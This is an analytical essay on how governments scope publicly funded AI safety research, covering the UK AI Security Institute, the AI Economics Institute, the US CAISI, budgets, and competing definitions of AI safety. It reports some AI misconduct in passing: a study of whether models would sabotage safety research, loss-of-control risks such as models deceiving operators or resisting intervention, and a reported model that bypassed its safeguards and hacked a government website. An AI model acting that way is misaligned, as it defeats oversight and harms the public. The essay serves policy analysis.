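# How public funders should scope a government AI safety research programme

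## What a scope decision is and who makes it

AI safety research studies the harms that artificial intelligence systems can cause and ways to prevent them. The companies that build these systems do a good deal of it, universities and charities do some, and several governments now pay for it by employing researchers or giving grants. A government that pays for this research has to set its programme's scope, which is the range of topics, methods and disciplines the programme may fund or carry out.

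Suppose a public agency can fund one more team, and three groups want the money. One tests new AI models for skill at attacking computer systems. Another runs experiments on whether conversations with a chatbot change what people believe. The third is a group of labour economists who want to measure how AI affects hiring and pay. A definition of AI safety will not settle the choice. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government policy paper that set up a national research body, uses a working definition that covers "physical, psychological, social, or economic harms", which includes the work of all three groups. Some researchers and officials want a narrower definition, but an agency that accepts the wide one must still choose which group to fund.

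### The kinds of research on offer

The cyber group's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to its users. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK's science and technology ministry, ran cyber evaluations on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. One simulated a multi-step attack, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete such a simulation from start to finish. The result is a measurement with no pass mark, and the model's release does not depend on it.

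Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because the training objective can differ from what developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers may train a model to predict the next word in a text when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and these aims only partly coincide. In one alignment study, the AI Security Institute tested whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. Alignment and most evaluation belong to technical safety research, which studies models and the software around them and draws mainly on computer science, mathematics and security.

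The persuasion group runs experiments and surveys on how people think and act when they use AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one experiment, a game in which a "detective" chats with a hidden player and tries to work out that player's gender. The hidden player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. People and a chatbot can each take either role, so over many rounds the researchers learn how well the chatbot reads intentions and how well it misleads.

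Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The labour economists' work is closest to this kind of research, though much of their evidence would come from employers and payrolls and little from AI models.

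### Three layers of scope

A funder setting the scope of a programme has to choose which risks it studies, which disciplines it hires from or funds, and which functions it performs (testing models, doing basic research, giving grants, writing standards or sharing information). Announcing "we cover cyber risk" settles only the first of these choices.

In its agenda, the AI Security Institute makes choices on all three. It lists six risks: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skill that could also help people make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. In choosing them, the Institute considers whether a harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it notably worse, and whether a government body is best placed to provide the remedy. For disciplines, it has hired specialists in machine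 learning, engineering, governance, cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. Its functions include testing models, developing safeguards, and attracting outside researchers with grants and published lists of open problems.

The layer of functions is the easiest to leave vague, because people describe the functions of the same kind of body differently. The UK government's paper listed evaluation, foundational research and information exchange. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which covers the earliest such bodies, listed research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation as part of all three. A funder who writes only "safety institute" into a plan has therefore not said whether the institute will write standards.

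A topic can be in scope on one layer and out on another, and this is true of the topics of all three groups that want the agency's money. The AI Security Institute wants to model large-scale risks, including threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, so the economists' subject is on its list of risks. But its agenda does not name economics among the disciplines it has hired, and the work it plans in this area is monitoring, through adoption data, interviews, case studies and field observation. For cyber risks, the Institute tests models before release, but there is no obvious equivalent test for unemployment.

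A funder that lists only "persuasion" as a topic leaves open which of two problems it wants studied. The UK government's paper includes persuasion both among the capabilities that malicious actors could exploit, next to cybercrime and weapons, and among the effects of AI on society, next to privacy harms and biased outputs. A team can study malicious use by probing the model before release. To study the effects on society, it may have to wait until the public is using the model and then work from usage data and incident reports.

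Even the cyber group's work is not purely technical. The AI Security Institute plans studies in which people of modest skill attempt cyber tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. These studies measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. They require recruited participants and a comparison group, which are behavioural science methods. An agency that chose the cyber testers over the persuasion group might soon need to hire people from the persuasion group.

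### Types of funder, and who decides

A public body's mandate is the official text that sets its purpose and scope. Who writes the mandate, and how much it leaves for others to decide, depends on the type of funder.

| Type of funder | Who does the research | Who draws the outline, and in what text | Who picks the topics, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | The body's own staff | A minister, in a policy paper or letter; sometimes a legislature, in a law | The director, through a research agenda and through hiring |
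| Grant programme | Outside teams | The minister or agency head who approves the programme | Programme staff, in the call for proposals; reviewers, who rank the bids |
| Research council | Mostly university researchers | A legislature, in the founding law | The council, in its strategy; review panels, proposal by proposal |

One body can belong to more than one row. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it also offers over £15 million in grants to outsiders.

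A minister can set the scope loosely and leave the director a good deal of room to adjust it. The UK government's paper fixed a mission and the Institute's initial functions, and named four areas for early evaluations. It said that these areas would probably expand and that the Institute would adjust its activities within the mission. The Institute's later agenda says that its list of risks may change and mentions an area under exploration, the use of AI models to produce child sexual abuse material. A director needs staff and a new document to add a topic at this level, but not a vote in parliament.

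A law is slower to change than a minister's paper, but it can give a body powers that the paper cannot. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website for AI policy, contrasts institutes that rely on companies' voluntary cooperation with the European Union's AI Office, which can request information from model providers and impose sanctions. When a legislature neither authorises nor funds a body, its scope depends partly on who is available to work there. The political philosopher Rob Reich, who worked at the US institute, recalled in a talk that Congress had never authorised or funded it, and he described its budget as "couch change" from the parent department (Reich (2025), *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). The staff stayed small, and Reich said one of his main qualifications was that Stanford University lent him to the government at no cost.

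A finance minister can also widen or narrow a programme through its budget, without changing its mandate. Ahead of the UK's autumn 2026 budget, HM Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), a review of the budget by the trade association techUK, lists £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £23 million for a separate AI Economics Institute. One answer to the agency's problem, then, is to fund both testing and economics, in separate institutes and at very different levels.

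Research councils leave the choice of individual projects to researchers. In the UK, the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 says that decisions on individual proposals should follow an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. The scope of a council's AI safety work therefore depends largely on what researchers propose and which proposals reviewers rank highly. This protects unfashionable topics from ministers, but reviewers can still reject them. A panel of computer scientists may well give a low score to a persuasion experiment that psychologists would fund, so whoever appoints the panel is also making a decision about scope, perhaps without realising it.

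### Why public money is needed at all

AI companies are rich and employ many safety researchers, so it is fair to ask why taxpayers should fund more of this work. The usual answer starts from the economics of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of a public good as something non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). A published method for detecting deception in a model meets both conditions. The company that funds the method pays the whole cost, and its competitors can use it for free.

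*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which makes this case for benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models), uses a parameter α, smaller than 1, for the share of the benefit that the producer can capture. In a simple version, a test costs C to build and is worth B to everyone together, and the company that builds it keeps αB. The company builds the test only if αB is greater than C, but society gains whenever B is greater than C. No company will therefore build a test for which C lies between αB and B, even though the test is worth having. In an invented example, a test costs £5 million and is worth £50 million to developers, regulators and buyers together. If its maker can keep 5 per cent of that, it would spend £5 million to gain £2.5 million. The problem grows as models improve, because valid tests become more valuable and also cost more to keep up to date.

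Harm to outsiders widens the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, where the victim bears the harm and the developer mostly does not. It also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

The shortage of safety research is probably uneven, and grants are not the only remedy, so the implications for a research funder are less clear than advocates sometimes suggest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because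 it does not receive the full value of its safety work. If real markets resemble this one, public money can add more by supporting safety work on the underlying model than on finished products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also finds that safety research is underprovided, which it attributes to high upfront costs and spillovers, and considers compulsory insurance against catastrophes as a correction. Insurers would still need to measure the danger, and a trustworthy measurement open to everybody is itself a public good.

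Blomquist and colleagues raise two further complications. Some safety work also makes models more capable, so a grant may pay for product development that a company would have done anyway. Governments can also free-ride, just as companies can. A middle-sized country, for example, might wait for a larger one to publish. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a state with enough resources and enough at stake may find it worthwhile to pay regardless of what others do. This part of the argument is weaker for smaller states, which have more reason to pick topics that nobody else is covering.

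Besides free-riding, another argument for public money is that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, because they profit from a reassuring result. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and the UK government complained in its paper that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. The companies also see some advantage in an outside examiner because, as Reich put it, they can then say credibly that "we are not grading our own homework".

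Public testing does not eliminate the conflict, however. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, and Araujo and colleagues report that critics fear this could compromise the institutes' impartiality. Reich himself worried that the public would mistake a narrow set of tests for a certificate of safety, and his colleagues stressed that the tests were not one.

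A conflict of interest can also affect which subjects a company studies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 per cent of the corporate AI papers it surveyed dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, compared with 6 per cent of the academic papers. Commercial interest therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a government that gave universities more money without specifying topics might get much the same mix.

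Finally, some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, the evaluator has to know which answers are right, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Both the UK government and *AI Safety Institutes* conclude that only government bodies can carry out certain national security evaluations. This is a strong argument for an in-house team with security clearance, and it favours the cyber testers over the other two groups. It doesn't strengthen the case for the persuasion researchers, who need volunteers and a laboratory, or for the economists, who could publish all their findings but can't start without data on how people and firms use AI at work.

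## How governments have set the scope so far

The UK and the US each set up an AI safety institute and renamed it in the first half of 2025. Renaming an institute does not in itself change its budget or staff. To learn from these cases, a funder has to look separately at the institute's name, the official text that sets its scope, and the work its staff went on to do. In the UK, these three did not all change together.

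### The UK's first list, November 2023

The UK government gave the AI Safety Institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission rules out almost nothing, so the Institute's list of four areas for early evaluations set the working limits. Three of those areas were dual-use capabilities, system safety and security, and loss of control. Dual-use evaluations would measure how far a model could help malicious actors with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation. Security evaluations would test how well a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to break them. Loss of control covered a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

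The remaining area, societal impacts, was the broadest. It covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. The government suggested research projects here too, on tools for finding bias in training data and on methods to stop personalised assistants from trapping users in a "filter bubble", where they see only what fits their existing views.

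The scope included security from the first day but barely covered economics. Michelle Donelan, the minister who signed the foreword, warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, yet none of the four areas covers jobs or the economy.

The government also set a rule that the Institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do. It named several British groups already studying societal impacts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A later minister who wanted the Institute to drop research on bias could therefore cite the founding paper, as long as others were in fact doing that research.

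### The renaming and the sentence on bias

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the Institute's new priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute got a new criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The statement most relevant to a funder was that the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

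In the same release, Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. These statements seem to conflict with the 2023 paper, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four evaluation areas. They are consistent with it if the Institute had done little on bias in its first fifteen months. In that case, the sentence changed the official text, and perhaps later hiring, much more than it changed any project already under way.

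Freedom of speech is an odder case, because the government was disclaiming a subject it had never publicly assigned to the Institute. None of the four areas of 2023 included it, and the nearest topics were disinformation and trust in institutions.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. His wording was slightly different: the Institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The words "such as" made a list of two topics open-ended, so a director could reasonably wonder whether it included privacy. Kyle added that his department was dealing with these topics through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (methods and services for checking that an AI system is trustworthy).

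The letter kept loss of control in scope, because Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report to argue that danger might also come from the models themselves. The new name might seem to exclude this area, since "security" suggests human attackers.

An exclusion clause, in the strict sense, is a sentence in a mandate or budget law that bars a body from a named topic. Kyle's sentence was less binding, because it appeared in a press release and a letter, and "will not focus on" is weaker than a ban. It would presumably allow the Institute to measure bias while testing a model for something else. A cautious director might still treat it as a ban, since the minister who wrote it also controlled the budget.

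### Whether bias research kept a home

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a small grant competition that Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran with Innovate UK, a public agency that funds business innovation. It opened on 16 October 2023 and closed on 13 December 2023, according to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The scheme had stopped taking applications fourteen months before Kyle pointed the committee to it, although the winners may still have been working on their projects.

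DSIT's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced* lists four winners, in higher education, healthcare, finance and recruitment. Each could receive up to £130,000, and the whole programme cost a little over £465,000. The AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26 alone was about 140 times the programme's total cost.

In December 2025, DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* concluded that organisations were still struggling to deal with bias in practice, partly because they need demographic data to detect it and have trouble using such data. This seems to support funding another round, but there is no sign of one in 2026. Universities may have won money for the subject elsewhere, for instance from the research councils.

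AI assurance had funding in 2026, most of it for companies. In March the minister answered a House of Lords question about government support for AI assurance firms by citing up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs promising British AI businesses (Lloyd, 2026, *New Businesses*). In October HM Treasury announced a further £60 million for the unit's procurement scheme, which pays companies to develop solutions to public problems. The scheme covers assurance, health care, AI security and safe adoption. techUK, a delivery partner for the government's plan for independent assurance services, put the new procurement money at £80 million and noted that the plan has no funding line of its own.

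The government has not announced that any of this scheme's money is set aside for work on bias, though a firm with a good bias-testing product might win a contract. Buying products is a poor substitute for research on questions that no product can yet answer.

In July 2026 a new prime minister also broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other ministries. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, but lists no new ministry for AI assurance. In the year after Kyle's letter, one of his two alternatives published its final results, and the following summer the other lost its parent department. A funder who drops a topic because another body covers it should ask for that body's budget and end date.

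### What the Institute went on doing

In May 2025, three months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published a research agenda with six risk domains, including Societal Resilience and Human Influence. The institute defined Human Influence as the risk that AI will manipulate, persuade, deceive or imperceptibly influence people, which is very close to a topic on the 2023 societal impacts list.

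| Societal impact listed in 2023 | Its place after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Kept, as the Human Influence domain |
| Psychological effects | No domain of their own; some fall under Human Influence |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | No domain of their own; could fit under Societal Resilience |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Outside the Institute's focus; Kyle pointed to work in DSIT |
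| Privacy harms | No domain, and Kyle named no other home |

A topic can drop out of scope without anyone deciding to exclude it, as privacy did. Kyle did not exclude it by name, and the Institute did not mention it in any of its six definitions. Other public bodies deal with privacy in general, but nobody announced who would study the privacy harms of the most advanced models.

The Institute described Societal Resilience as covering the risks that emerge when advanced AI is widely deployed and "interact[s] with economic and societal structures". This added economic effects, which were absent from the four areas of 2023, to the Institute's published priorities a few months after its name had become narrower. DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes an Institute scheme that gives grants to outside researchers to study the problems that AI is likely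 to cause society in the near future. The first awards were due in February 2025, the month of the renaming.

The most visible addition was criminal misuse, for which the Institute had a working test by May. Its staff, with other parts of government, wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting a company's internal controls. They repeated and reworded the requests to make a large dataset, put it to several models, and had another language model grade each answer as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. The Institute acknowledged that the test used only single text requests and measured only whether a model would comply. It planned experiments with human participants to find out whether the answers would actually help a criminal.

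In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed Human Influence and Societal Resilience among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy. Its work on people and society therefore continued after the renaming.

However, a list of topics is weak evidence of how much effort goes into each one. The Institute leaves its work on dual-use science out of the public agenda, and it withholds some of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive. The agenda also does not show how staff or money are divided among domains, so the list would look the same whether Human Influence had grown after 2025 or shrunk to a few people.

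### A separate institute for the economy

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced a new institute for the economics of AI in her annual Mais Lecture on economic policy in March 2026, as AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reported. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), followed on 8 June. It makes the Institute a joint research organisation of HM Treasury and DSIT. Its scope covers productivity, labour markets and growth, and whether the gains from AI reach all regions, income groups, sectors and generations.

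This was partly a reorganisation, as the new body absorbed DSIT's Future of Work Unit, including its work programme and access to LinkedIn data. The government modelled the body on the AI Security Institute, a specialist team inside government with outside hires and considerable freedom. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the IMF, became chair.

The Institute's two functions are to build the evidence and to construct models and scenarios of where AI might take the economy. It will also commission research from outsiders. It does not set policy, and it is supposed to avoid work that universities or companies could do equally well. The government gave the AI Safety Institute much the same rule in 2023.

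It depends heavily on companies for evidence. More than 20 large firms agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement promising collaboration and "insights" about AI use. The statement does not commit any of the four to share a particular dataset. The government also plans to use public records, and the Institute is working with the tax authority and the national statistics office to find out what data researchers could use.

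The new institute is to assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), discusses higher productivity before any other economic effect and treats job losses as one of several possible results, whereas a safety institute would start from the harm. This approach may well produce better economics. But the prospectus mentions the AI Security Institute only as a model to copy and does not say how the two institutes' subjects differ, even though the AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience work covers economic structures. Both institutes, or neither, might study whether a failure in a widely used AI model could stop payments across several banks.

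Australia makes a similar division in its national strategy. The minister Andrew Charlton describes his government's AI plan as having one pillar for sharing the benefits of AI and another for keeping Australians safe. A research director would need more detail than such a plan provides to decide whom to hire.

The July 2026 reorganisation left the AI Economics Institute with only one of its two parent departments, HM Treasury. The Cabinet Office did not mention the Institute in its account of the changes. By October, a new chancellor, John Healey, had given the Institute more money.

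### What the October 2026 Budget paid for

The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave new money to several AI bodies. Press coverage listed the totals side by side, but most had no stated period, so those totals cannot be converted into annual budgets.

| Body | New money | Years it covers | Funding already planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Not stated | £60 million a year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
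| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Three years | Not stated |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Not stated | None (new body) |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not stated | None (new body) |

In research budgets published a year earlier, DSIT (2025) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, an amount meant to maintain its current operations. Before the Budget, the Institute therefore faced a 9 per cent cut followed by flat funding. The extra £120 million would bring its annual budget to £100 million if spread over three years, or £90 million if spread over four. Either would be a large increase, but its exact size will be unclear until the government publishes the period.

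The AI Economics Institute will receive £23 million over three years, or about £7.7 million a year. The £10 million a year that HM Treasury promised for work on jobs and industry may be this money plus the Institute's existing funding. If the AI Security Institute's extra money also runs for three years, the government added about five times as much for security testing and research as for economics. HM Treasury and techUK both list the AI Economics Institute's funding under regional growth, separately from AI security funding. If a finance ministry later protected "AI security" from cuts, that would not automatically protect research on jobs.

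The AI Biosecurity Lab's £100 million should not all be counted as funding for AI safety research. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists the Lab's first two tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Most of this work uses AI as a research tool. The Lab also covers risks that AI itself creates, but they do not come first. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million, mainly as credits for using their models, which cannot be spent on salaries.

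The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw this as part of a wider strategy of creating new institutions outside government departments. The Lab fits that description, but the AI Security Institute sits within the Cabinet Office and the AI Economics Institute began as a joint body of two ministries. In all three cases, the government created a new body with its own name, leadership and budget to cover a new subject.

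In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also gave the AI Security Institute a new role in helping to work out how to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Responding to emergencies requires different staff and working hours from testing models. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will investigate and respond to such incidents, so the Institute may end up advising on them more than responding directly.

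An institute can be unable to study a topic even when its mandate covers it. In the same speech, Narayan announced that the Institute had resumed testing the most advanced models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US government had previously blocked testing bodies outside the country from accessing such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British mandate did not change during that time.

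### The United States

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Its main early functions were research, standards and cooperation, the same pattern that Araujo, Fort and Guest found across the first institutes. Reich recalled that Congress had never authorised the institute, so the Secretary of Commerce could change its scope without a vote in Congress.

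On 3 June 2025, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would stay within NIST, continue to rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and help industry write voluntary standards.

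The new text covers a narrow set of risks. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and it is to focus on "demonstrable risks". Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of the six tasks he listed mentions bias, privacy or employment. They mention influence on people only as "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems. A team that wanted to study whether chatbots change beliefs would therefore find it easier to justify the project with a Chinese model than with an American one.

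Lutnick also broadened CAISI's functions. It is to assess foreign AI systems and how widely people adopt them, look for backdoors in them, and track international competition. It also represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. These intelligence, trade policy and diplomatic tasks compete with model testing for staff. The statement included no budget, so readers can't tell from it whether CAISI got more people for the added work.

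The four research bodies with a published scope compare as follows.

| Body | Risks or effects in scope | Disciplines | In-house or grants | Official text on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Cyber, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Machine learning, engineering, governance, cybersecurity, biology, social sciences | Mostly in-house, with over £15 million in grants | Policy paper of 2023, changed by the minister in February 2025 |
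| AI Economics Institute (UK) | Productivity, jobs, growth, distribution of gains | Mainly economics | In-house, with some commissioned research | Policy paper of June 2026 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | Biological threats, including those that AI makes worse | AI and biological science | Own staff in a non-profit body, with partners | Cabinet Office paper of October 2026 |
| CAISI (US) | "Demonstrable" national security risks; foreign AI systems | None named | In-house, with voluntary agreements | Secretary's statement of June 2025 |

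All four texts came from ministers or their departments, and none needed a vote. That let the UK government quickly add crime to its scope and the US government add foreign competition, and it made bias just as quick to remove.

"Demonstrable" may be the most important word in the American text, and Lutnick did not define it. On a strict reading, it covers only risks that somebody has shown, in a test or in the world. In June 2025 a sceptic could have argued that an AI system escaping its developers' control was not such a risk. That was harder to argue by October 2026. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described security incidents that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused during testing, and an OpenAI model that bypassed its safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A scope limited to demonstrable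 risks can therefore grow without being rewritten, but somebody has to demonstrate each new risk first, and a research body allowed to study only demonstrated risks is badly placed to do that.

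## How widely to define AI safety

The word "demonstrable" limits CAISI to risks supported by evidence. Most mandates also limit the kinds of harm a body may study, and those limits depend on what their writers take "AI safety" to mean. A funder can choose among three definitions, and the choice determines whether many grant applications are eligible.

### Three definitions and five topics

The severe-risk definition covers large-scale harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under the all-harms definition, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, however small the harm or simple the system. The engineering definition uses "safety" in the same sense as lift or aircraft safety. Researchers look for ways a system can fail in use, estimate how likely each failure is, and try to reduce the risk. This definition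 covers trivial failures as well as fatal ones, but not harm that occurs without a failure.

| Sample topic | Severe-risk definition | All-harms definition | Engineering definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model that helps someone make a dangerous virus | In | In | In, if the model has safeguards and they fail |
| An AI agent that escapes its operators' control | In | In | In |
| A hiring tool that marks down women | Out | In | In only if equal treatment is one of the tool's requirements |
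| A warehouse robot that misreads shelves in poor light | Out | In, if it could hurt someone | In |
| Job losses from a model that works as intended | In only if they are very large | In | Out |

The severe-risk definition is wider than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and sorts them into three categories. Malicious use includes AI-generated content for crime, influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. These categories cover the subjects of the cyber testers, persuasion researchers and labour economists seeking the agency's funding.

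The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these after a consultation. They argued that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, consider the broader concerns. Their narrower scope is limited to effects that come with the most advanced capabilities, but it can still include social subjects as well as technical ones. A minister who expects a "frontier risks" mandate to exclude economists will therefore need to write that exclusion into the text.

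### The argument for counting social harms

The UK government's working definition of AI safety in 2023 covered social and economic harms, but its new institute spent most of its effort elsewhere. Philosophers distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are applying, from the "operative" concept, which actually guides their decisions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find the same split across the field. Many researchers would accept a definition that covers all harms from AI if asked, yet they treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the operative concept should change.

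1. The boundary of a field has practical effects. It influences what researchers read, whom they work with, which experts politicians consult and which projects get money.
2. A good definition of AI safety should therefore do two things: explain why the research that everybody already calls AI safety belongs together, and help to reduce harm from AI.
3. The all-harms definition gives the best explanation. A definition limited to catastrophes from future systems would leave out much of the field's central technical work, which uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A definition limited to engineering methods would leave out theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.
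4. The all-harms definition is also best for reducing harm. A research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they should prevent will do better than one that first sets some projects aside.
5. Research on bias, privacy and economic harm therefore belongs to AI safety, and the people who do it should share conferences, teams and funders with those who work on catastrophes.

A good example supports the third step. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data, so a funder who pays for better ways to filter that data may make progress on both. But the step is a weaker objection to the severe-risk definition than to the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise. That definition focuses on *future* systems, so its supporters have to argue that lessons from today's models will carry over. A mandate for severe risks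 from frontier AI covers the models that companies are selling now, so the programme's staff can test for those risks directly.

The weakest premise is in the fourth step, which assumes that the funder ranks projects correctly. A funder that always picks the best project available will do at least as well choosing from all harm-reducing projects as from only those that deal with catastrophes, because the first set includes the second. Harding and Kirk-Giannini build correct ranking into their comparison by describing an ideal community that prioritises research on its expected contribution, but adopting a wide definition does not make a review panel behave like that.

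Limiting a programme to severe risks can either prevent or cause a funding mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Project A would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, saving an average of 100 lives a year. Project B would correct bad advice from a chatbot, saving 20 lives a year for certain. A panel that ranks projects by merit would pick A, but a panel that treats very small probabilities as zero would pick B. A severe-risk mandate would prevent that mistake by excluding B. But if A's supporters have exaggerated its effect tenfold, A would save an average of only 10 lives a year. B would then be the better project, and the mandate would still exclude it.

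Whether the wider definition reduces more harm depends on which of these errors panels tend to make. I can't guess that better than anyone else, so the useful evidence is a panel's own record of what it funded and turned down.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still be funded wherever it had more merit than the alternatives, though they suspect it often would not have. This reply works if the funding panel judges merit well.

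Accepting a broad definition of AI safety doesn't settle what a funder should assign to one body, because defining a field is different from dividing up the work. A heart clinic can turn away patients with broken legs without denying that broken legs are a medical matter. Similarly, a government could accept that bias research is AI safety and still assign it to a body other than its model testers, though the broad definition does count against assigning it to nobody.

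### Rights and political harms

Even the all-harms definition excludes some topics. It covers research on preventing distorted elections and private concentrations of power, because these are harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that some political catastrophes, such as a population permanently losing its say in government, are larger versions of problems that researchers on social harms already study. But they place many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety. One is whether a ministry has the right to let a model decide benefit claims, since the answer might be no even if the model made fewer mistakes than officials do. They also treat justice for people whom AI has already harmed as mainly a separate goal.

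An all-harms definition of AI safety covers some rights better than others. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. Research on discrimination and privacy fits the definition well. A study of how people can challenge automated decisions fits much less well, because such challenges are mainly meant to put right harm that has already happened. A funder who wants that study should name remedies in the mandate.

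### What the published research covers

One way to define a field is to look at what researchers publish under its name. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven.

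Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training labels are wrong. The next largest were lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, and lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals differ from what people want. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making technology safe, and that presenting it as a project about human extinction drives away researchers who could contribute.

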